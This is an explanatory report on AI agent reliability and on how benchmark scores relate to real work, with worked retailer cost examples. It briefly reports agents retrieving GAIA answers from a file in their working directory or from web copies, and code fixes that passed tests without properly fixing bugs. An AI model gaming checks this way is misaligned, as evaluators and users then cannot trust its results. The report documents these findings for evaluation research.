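Repeated success is one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions drawn from the safety practices of aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and similar industries. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. Robustness means coping when conditions change, and predictability means that the agent's confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means that failures do limited harm.

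Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that nobody can yet state those conditions for an agent that may encounter any website or request. They instead offer twelve working measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | Formula |
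|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p̂* − 1)² over tasks, where *p̂* is the share of successful runs |
| | Types of action | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between runs |
| | Resources | e^(−CV), where CV is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults, environment and wording (three measures) | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
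| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and accuracy, over groups of runs with similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
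| | Harm | 1 − average severity of violations, over tasks that have one |

Agent A would score 1 for outcome consistency. Agent B would score (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16 over a very large number of runs, but an average of about 0.33 over five runs, because a few runs often agree by chance. Consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every request and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the retailer choose which decisions to check. An agent that reports 95% confidence whenever it is right and 90% whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, but the retailer could catch every mistake by sending any decision below 92% to a clerk.

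The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability:

R = (R_con + R_rob + R_pred)/3.

Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score for predictability because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. They calculate safety separately, as

R_saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm),

where S_comp is compliance and S_harm is the harm measure. They keep it out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that breaks a rule on 1% of tasks, and does the worst possible harm each time, still has a safety score of 0.99. For this reason they propose treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint on deployment, whatever the other scores are.

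### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, after an earlier audit found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the team set the models' temperature to zero, which reduces random variation in their output.

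To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also changed the format of data and tools, and introduced faults, such as timeouts, into 20% of the agents' calls to outside software. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious its errors were.

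Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. On the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

Calibration clearly improved, especially in Claude models, though most agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Recent models also broke fewer rules. For every model, the most common violation on τ-bench was the one the retailer fears, getting an amount of money wrong.

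Outcome consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and therefore vary more between runs. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Consistency alone is not enough, because an agent can score well by failing regularly. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, well above several agents that solve three times as many tasks.

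Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures did not noticeably improve on GAIA, and in some recent models it got worse. It generally improved on τ-bench, but from a very low level. For most models on τ-bench, accepting only the most confident results was no better than choosing at random. A retailer whose clerks checked only low-confidence refunds would therefore miss many mistakes.

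Most agents coped well with faults and changes of format, but rewording the instructions reduced some models' accuracy, particularly on GAIA. The good results for faults may partly reflect a mild test. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would end in a failure that the agent had to handle.

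Even the small rise in overall reliability may partly reflect higher accuracy. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has a Brier score of 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard, at 80.0%, scored 0.81, slightly worse than if it had reported 80% confidence every time.

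Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work and that they tried only one kind of agent software on each. Their safety results depend on a language model's judgement, and other researchers might choose different measures or weights. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy. Consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time.

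The study also needed corrections. The preprint's formula scored outcome consistency as zero on every task where the five runs disagreed, so its published range of 30% to 75% is too low. Scores on the current leaderboard range from 55% to 87%. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in their working directory or from copies on the web, and blocked both before producing the final results.

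### Whether greater capability makes reliability redundant

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy, so higher accuracy alone may not make them reliable.

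The difference shrinks as accuracy rises. If A and B both averaged 99%, their pass^5 would be 0.99 and 0.95. For an agent that suggests replies to customers, that gap would hardly matter. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. At 10,000 requests a week, that is between ten mistakes a week and one every ten weeks. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that accuracy, though they offer this as a judgement rather than a finding.

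They also concede that reliability may be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their results continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They expect progress to slow, because cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% may be about as hard as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. Their case for measuring reliability separately doesn't depend on that forecast, since the retailer has to decide about the agents it can buy now.

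### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons, which measure task length in skilled human working time, offer another view of the gap between occasional and dependable success. To estimate them, METR fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, most of them in software:

S(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 80%. Both horizons are measured in human time. They don't show how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

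METR has used two sets of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0 and the larger Time Horizon 1.1, and their results are not interchangeable. The figures below for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 come from version 1.0. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports the Opus 4.5 figures.

| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
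|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Time Horizon 1.0 | About 55 minutes | About 20 minutes | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Time Horizon 1.0 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

The newer model's 50% horizon is about five times as long, but its 80% horizon is only about a third longer. This difference is weak evidence of a trend. METR corrected its method in March 2026, after publishing the Opus figures and before publishing the Sonnet ones, and it finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates across all models. In a January post (METR, 2026), one of the original work's main authors also warns that people overstate how precise the horizons are.

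Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give another reason to distrust the 80% figures. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Both 80% horizons in the table fall in that range, where a slight change in an agent's success rate can correspond to a large change in task length.

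An agent with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes could solve the same four-fifths of 27-minute tasks every time, like agent A, or solve each of them four times out of five, like agent B. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's repeated runs, which separates these possibilities better. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is, on average, 2.3 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon on version 1.0 and 2.4 times shorter on version 1.1. For agents like A, the two lengths would be the same.

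Researchers disagree about how an AI agent's risk of failure changes as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the risk is the same for each minute a human would need to do the task. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would then be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. That ratio fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not Opus 4.5. Ord has since withdrawn the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because more flexible curves suggest that the risk falls as the agent gets further into a task.

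Zhao shows that the curves cannot establish this. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with each additional hour of task length on hard tasks and with each additional ten hours on easy ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Among runs that have not yet failed, the average risk of failure is 28% in the first hour and 7% in the eleventh. The risk appears to fall only because nearly all the runs that last ten hours are on easy tasks.

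Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the risk of failure were constant throughout each task, an agent would be as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a comparable two-hour task once. In the version 1.0 data, five leading models repeated their successes more often than this would predict. Either the risk rises during a task, or the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Zhao cannot tell which, and the result on version 1.1 depends on how METR obtained the human times.

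Many uses need far more than 80% reliability, but METR publishes no 99% horizon. Extending its curve through the two Opus 4.5 figures would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that result probably reflects the choice of curve more than the model's ability. Ord notes that another curve, which fits the data almost as well, gives 99% horizons only a twentieth as long. METR says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure these horizons properly. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because one broken task in a hundred would account for all the failures that a 99% success rate allows.

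## From benchmark scores to performance in real work

Even an accurate score for a reliable agent depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks, and the retailer's customers will bring a different mix. If we know how often the agent fails on each type of task, we can calculate how much that difference would change the score.

### How the mix of tasks changes the error rate

Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of four types of request, and an agent gets 2%, 5%, 10% and 40% of them wrong. Its average error rate on the benchmark is (2 + 5 + 10 + 40)/4 = 14.25%. In the retailer's workload, the mix of tasks it gives the agent, the same four types make up 10%, 10%, 20% and 60% of requests, because an online form handles most of the easy ones. The retailer would therefore see an error rate of 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 26.7%.

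If *w*ᵢ is the share of type *i* in the user's workload, *b*ᵢ its share of the benchmark and *e*ᵢ the agent's error rate on it, then

user's error − benchmark error = Σ(*w*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)*e*ᵢ.

| Type of request | Error rate | Benchmark's weight | Retailer's weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 2% | 25% | 10% | −0.30 points |
| Simple refund | 5% | 25% | 10% | −0.75 points |
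| Partial refund | 10% | 25% | 20% | −0.50 points |
| Disputed refund | 40% | 25% | 60% | +14.00 points |
| Total | | | | +12.45 points |

The error rate can also be lower in real work than on the benchmark. A shop whose workload is split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% would see an error rate of 7.2%, about half the benchmark figure.

A different mix of requests can change which agent is better. Suppose a rival agent has error rates of 12%, 14%, 16% and 20%. Its average error on the benchmark is 15.5%, slightly worse than the first agent's, but its error on the retailer's workload is 17.8%, which is better than the first agent's. At 10,000 requests a week, choosing the benchmark's winner would lead to 890 more mistakes each week.

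Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, calls this an exposure effect. An organisation does worse than the benchmark suggests exactly when it tends to use the system more for tasks the system handles worse. If the benchmark weights *n* task types equally, the gap is *n* times the covariance between the organisation's task weights and the system's error rates, which is positive in this case. Gans argues that organisations should consider auditing their own mix of tasks before committing to a system, and that providers should report performance by task category so that customers can reweight it.

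However, reweighting a small test makes the estimate less precise. If the benchmark had 25 items of each type, the standard error of the agent's average would be 3.2 points before reweighting and 6.0 points after, because the reweighted average would depend mostly on 25 disputed refunds. Drawing the 100 items in the shop's own proportions would reduce the standard error to 4.1 points.

The formula also assumes that the agent fails on disputed refunds as often in the shop as in the test. If its error rate on type *i* changes to *e*′ᵢ in real use, the overall error changes by a further Σ*w*ᵢ(*e*′ᵢ − *e*ᵢ). For example, if the agent gets 50% of real disputed refunds wrong instead of 40%, the retailer's error rises by another 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, to 32.7%. The retailer can correct for a different mix by reweighting published scores, but it has to observe real work to find out whether the error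 rates have changed.

### A model of scattered knowledge

The exposure effect can help or hurt a user. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes conditions in which it nearly always hurts. In this model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system has the correct answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. The correct answers vary along the line like a random walk, so an estimate is less certain when the nearest known points are further away.

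For a task *x* between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

σ²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*)/(*b* − *a*).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap of length 2 it peaks at 0.5, and in a gap of length 8 it peaks at 2. The average error over a gap is one-sixth of its length.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span, weighted by distance walked, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A benchmark that weighted every gap equally would give an average error of 5/6 = 0.83, while users would experience 6.8/6 = 1.13.

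In general,

average gap that users meet = average gap × (1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. For the bridge, CV² is (3/5)² = 0.36. If the known points are scattered completely at random, CV is 1, and users meet gaps twice as long as the average.

This affects whether someone should use the system. Gans sets the value of an answer at 1 − σ²/*q*, where *q* is the error the user can tolerate, and the value of not using the system at 0. If *q* is 1, a user relying on the benchmark's figure would expect to gain 0.17 per task but would actually lose 0.13. A user who could see where the pylons were and relied on the system only over short spans would gain 0.67 on a fifth of the tasks, or 0.13 per task overall. Few users can do this at present, since the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were often poor at distinguishing their successes from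 their failures.

More knowledge reduces the errors but doesn't make them more even. If the bridge had twice as many pylons, its spans would be 1 and 4 metres. The average span underfoot would fall to 3.4 metres, still 1.36 times the plain average. Gans suggests that this is why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

The pessimistic result depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line while the benchmark samples each gap equally. Long gaps then receive more of the users' tasks and also have larger errors. In practice, a benchmark can concentrate on hard tasks, as FrontierMath does, and so understate how well a system would serve ordinary users. Developers may also train most heavily on what users ask most often, which would make the gaps shortest where users have the most tasks.

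Gans presents the random walk and the single line as simplifications. He shows that users would still encounter the emptier regions more often if the space had many dimensions, although the factor 1 + CV² might not apply there. The model explains how a benchmark could systematically overstate a system's performance, but Gans does not use it to estimate the size of this effect for any real benchmark.

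### Standards that automated tests leave out

For a program, checking whether software works is easier than checking whether other programmers will want to keep it. METR (2026) measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes for open-source Python projects. It recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

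The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's automated tests. They did not know whether a person or an AI model had written each change. They said whether they would merge each one into the project or ask for more work.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, and a merge rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%.

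After this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their automated scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that an average model passed the tests on about 58% of the bugs, and that maintainers would have merged its fixes for only about 23% of them, or 33% after the adjustment.

METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. That figure comes from only 47 human-written changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%, so it is large either way.

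Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke another part of the software, or passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 bugs respectively, but GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models, which a buyer comparing only test scores would have missed.

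METR does not claim that the models cannot produce acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review. METR expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems. The review also differed from real work in ways that could favour either side. Maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the AI models, but they may have recognised some of the human changes from years earlier.

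The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not hold for the models of late 2026. METR's evidence on whether the gap is growing is weak. Across all five models, merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR kept only the models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The retailer's agent could have the same problem. It might refund the right amount and pass an automated check of the database, but send a message that makes the customer shop elsewhere.

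### When people use the system

The retailer could have its clerks or customers consult the AI instead of letting it decide by itself. A test of the model alone may then be a poor predictor of the result, because people choose what to tell the model and what to do with its answer.

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this on medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

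The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or went to a website they trusted. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best course of action about as often as the people using AI, but was clearly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one.

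| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names one when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant names one in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

The table shows that information was lost at two points. First, participants often left out relevant symptoms. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the relevant information, and participants added more later in seven of those. Second, when a model suggested a relevant condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so their lists were only slightly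 more accurate than the models' suggestions.

The models made some of the mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. A model correctly told one to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The benchmark scores were poor predictors of these results. Bean, Payne and colleagues chose 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, to match the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

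Simulated patients did not predict real people's results much better. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations. Its success at this across scenarios was unrelated to that of real people, and its success at choosing what to do was only weakly related to theirs. Real participants' results also varied more, whereas in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the best course of action either every time or never. This should worry the retailer, because τ-bench also uses a language model to play the customer.

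Doctors can have the same difficulty as the public. The paper cites one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model helped doctors only slightly with diagnosis. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors with its help.

The experiment has important limits. Participants only imagined being ill, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or take the advice more seriously. Participants received £2.25 each and had little reason to persist. The ten scenarios cover only a small part of medicine.

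The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the specific figures describe three models that are now out of date. A newer model might ask better questions before answering, which would address the first loss of information. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them will do better. The result is still a good reason to test with real users.

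### Information that a request leaves out

Benchmark writers usually try to include everything needed for one correct answer, but customers and colleagues often leave gaps because they expect the other person to fill them.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, built a test that preserves some of these gaps. They work at Surge AI, the vendor behind DAYJOB. Their test simulates an online retailer of computer parts, with customers, orders, products and support tickets. People with customer support experience wrote the tasks. In late 2025, the researchers ran models from seven companies on 150 tasks, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40%.

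Weaker models often failed at basic tool use. For example, when GPT-4o had to find high-priority tickets, it entered "high" in the status field instead of the priority field. Some models searched for a brand as two words when the database stored it as one, found nothing, and told the customer that the shop did not carry it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible search error and tried a different search.

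Stronger models mostly failed to infer things that nobody had stated. In one task, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". One customer wanted a refund because her son had used her card without permission, and she mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier. A human clerk would conclude that she had something to send back. GPT-5 retrieved the ticket but did not flag it.

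This is evidence that unstated context causes failures even when a system can operate the tools, but it does not measure real work. The shop was simulated, a language model graded the results, and the paper supports its ranking of failures with examples rather than counts. Developers have since replaced all the leading models it tested. A newer agent may well recognise the return, though it would still lack a shop's unwritten rules.

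### Faster coding and finished work

A system can also do its part of a job well without making the whole job much faster. The best-known evidence comes from software development, though the results have changed quickly.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This surprised many experts, because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help.

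METR later found that maintainers would reject many fixes that passed those tests. This makes the slowdown somewhat less surprising, because a developer who receives a working but untidy fix still has to read it and clean it up.

The 2025 result no longer applies to current tools. In a follow-up with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's task time.

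Both estimates are probably too low, because the developers who benefited most from AI had the most reason to stay out of the study. Some refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others withheld certain tasks. In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggest and that this kind of trial had become unreliable. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who was willing to join.

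Task selection may already have affected the first trial. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he avoided submitting important or daunting tasks in case he had to do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, where he thought AI might have helped more.

Suppose AI saves a developer 40% of the time on half of her tasks and nothing on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true saving across all her tasks is 20%. If she withholds from the trial two-thirds of the tasks AI helps with, it will help with only a quarter of the tasks that remain, and the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

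Asking developers directly avoids the problem of withheld tasks, but METR found in its first study that people's estimates of their own speed-up could be quite unreliable. Its May 2026 survey asked separately about speed and about the value of the work. This distinction is important because a developer can quickly finish work that nobody needed. METR (2026) calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence.

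Writing useful code is only one part of releasing software. People also have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product, and these stages can become a bottleneck if AI speeds up only the coding.

If coding takes a share *s* of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If coding takes 40% of the time needed for each release and AI makes it three times as fast, releases could become about 36% more frequent. Even if coding became instantaneous, the increase could not exceed 67%, because the other stages would take as long as before.

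The benefit could be even smaller if developers later throw away some of the extra code. Users also have limited time and attention, so better coding models may do little to increase the number of programs people want.

The retailer could run into a similar limit. If its agent settles requests in seconds but a manager has to approve every payment over a certain amount, customers with large claims will wait almost as long as before.

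### Test results that carried over

Failing a test has sometimes been a better guide to real work than passing one. In METR's study, maintainers also reviewed 31 AI-written changes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 bugs. They found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one bug, so for these models a failed test usually meant that the work was not good enough. The sample is small, and the true share of bugs with a wrongly rejected fix could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more faulty tests, but it looked for tests that could reject a correct fix, whereas METR counted correct fixes that the tests had rejected.

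Improvement in benchmark scores over time has also partly carried over to real work. Maintainers would have merged more fixes from newer models than from older ones, even if merge rates rose more slowly than scores. In METR's trials, AI slowed developers down in early 2025 but probably sped them up later that year. Rising scores were enough to predict that AI would become more useful to programmers, but not how much time it would save them.

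Benefits found in experiments have also appeared in ordinary jobs. The consulting experiment found large gains on product-development tasks, and Gans cites an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT improved the speed and quality of professional writing. He also cites a field study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in which an AI assistant raised the average productivity of customer-support staff. That is encouraging for the retailer, whose work is similar. But the benefit varied substantially between workers and types of problem, and the workers could stop a bad suggestion from reaching the customer, a safeguard missing when an agent pays refunds by itself.

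## How evaluation results enter deployment decisions

An organisation needs more than a success rate to decide whether to use a system. Before testing an agent, the retailer needs to state what job the agent would do, how much harm a mistake would do and how many mistakes it could tolerate. If it sets the tolerable failure rate after seeing the results, it may choose whatever rate its favourite agent achieved. It can then test the agents on its own past requests, in the same mix that customers send. Afterwards it can leave the job to clerks, have a clerk review the agent's decisions, or let the agent act without review.

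### What a mistake costs

Suppose each request that the agent settles correctly saves the retailer $10 of a clerk's time, and each one it gets wrong costs $1,000, perhaps because the money goes to a fraudster. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the average gain per request without review is

10*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*).

The retailer's expected gain per request is positive only if the success rate, *p*, is above 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. At 97%, the retailer gains an average of $9.70 per request from successes and loses $30 from failures, a net loss of $20.30.

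Now suppose a clerk can review each decision for $2 and catches 90% of the failures. Only a tenth of the failures then do any damage, so the average gain is

10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) − 2.

At 97%, this comes to 9.70 − 3 − 2 = $4.70. With 10,000 requests a week, the retailer would make $47,000 by reviewing the agent's decisions and lose $203,000 by not reviewing them.

| Success rate | Gain without review | Gain with review | Best choice |
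|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −$91.00 | −$3.00 | No use |
| 97% | −$20.30 | $4.70 | Use with review |
| 99.5% | $4.95 | $7.45 | Use with review |
| 99.9% | $8.99 | $7.89 | Use without review |

Review is the best choice for any success rate between about 92.7% and 99.8%. An agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time would make money without review, but more with it, because review prevents more damage than it costs.

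These results depend heavily on how many failures the clerks catch. If they caught fewer than about 74%, the 97% agent would lose money even with review. People accept wrong answers from AI, as the consultants did in the experiment with GPT-4. The retailer could measure its clerks' catch rate by slipping decisions it knows are wrong into their queue. It should also check how often they overturn correct decisions, which isn't in the formula.

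Limiting the damage can be easier than improving the agent. If a cap on refunds reduced the cost of a failure to $50, the retailer would gain $8.20 per request from the 97% agent without review and $7.55 with it. The retailer would then need the clerks only for claims above the cap.

The retailer could also set a different policy for each type of request. Suppose the agent's 97% average success rate combines 99.9% on simple requests, which make up 80% of the total, with 85.4% on disputes. Using the agent for disputes loses money even with review. If the agent handles only the simple requests, without review, the retailer gains about $7.19 per request across the whole workload, compared with $4.70 from reviewing everything. But it would need good evidence for the 99.9% success rate.

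### How many trials are enough

If an agent fails with probability *f*, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. That level of confidence requires about 3/*f* trials without a failure, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

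One failure in 300 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.6%. An evaluator who sees one failure would need about 470 trials to support a rate below 1%. A test that allows no failures will also reject many good agents. An agent that fails only 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

In the cost example, the retailer should drop review only if the failure rate is below about 0.22%. Showing this would take around 1,350 trials with no failures. The retailer could easily run that many by starting with review, since it receives that many requests in a day. If clerks miss a tenth of the failures, it would need about 1,500 trials.

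However, a day's requests may not be independent. If an agent misreads one clause of the refund policy, it will fail on every request that involves the clause, and a slow day may not include any. Running the same requests repeatedly causes a similar problem. Suppose the retailer runs 30 requests ten times each, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for grouped items, the 300 trials provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones, which would support a failure rate below about 5.5%, not 1%.

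The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. Fraudsters who discover a request that fools the agent will send it again, so the failure rate can rise quickly after launch. If the developer updates the model, the earlier trials were run on a system the retailer no longer uses. If the retailer adjusts its prompts until the agent passes old requests, the retailer needs new requests for the final test.

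### How teams test agents in practice

Few teams seem to test this formally. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and conducted 20 case studies between April and November 2025. Their main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot.

Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the agent's output, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. With so few answers, the 74% figure has a range of about 59% to 89% from sampling error alone. In 15 of the 20 case studies, the team had no benchmark of its own and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system with real users.

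The interviews suggest reasons for this. Public data are scarce in regulated industries, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Some products differ for every client, so one test would not suit them all. Feedback can also arrive late. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, and its mistakes show up only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. The retailer is better placed because it has old support tickets with known outcomes. Four of the five teams that built benchmarks used existing material of this kind.

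Only 39% of respondents compared their agent with the software or staff it would replace. Without that comparison, a team doesn't know what the agent saves, so it can't replace the $10 in the cost example with its own figure.

Teams that could not make an agent reliable enough usually restricted it. In the survey, 68% of agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the case studies, the agent followed a sequence of tasks the team had set in advance. One agent investigated software faults but could only write reports for engineers, who made any changes themselves. Others worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, until their output passed checks. Many teams launched their agents inside their own company first, where mistakes did less harm and colleagues could spot them.

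Some teams had a language model score how confident it was in each of an agent's answers. They sent the low-scoring answers to experts, along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without the random sample, the experts would never have seen the wrong answers that the model had scored highly.

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability more through the design of the whole system than through better models. The study shows that teams believe this but can't confirm it, because it did not measure how often the agents failed. It also left out projects that never reached a pilot, and its respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks. The share of organisations with agents in production is also uncertain. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) collects estimates ranging from 2% to 57%, depending on what counts as production.

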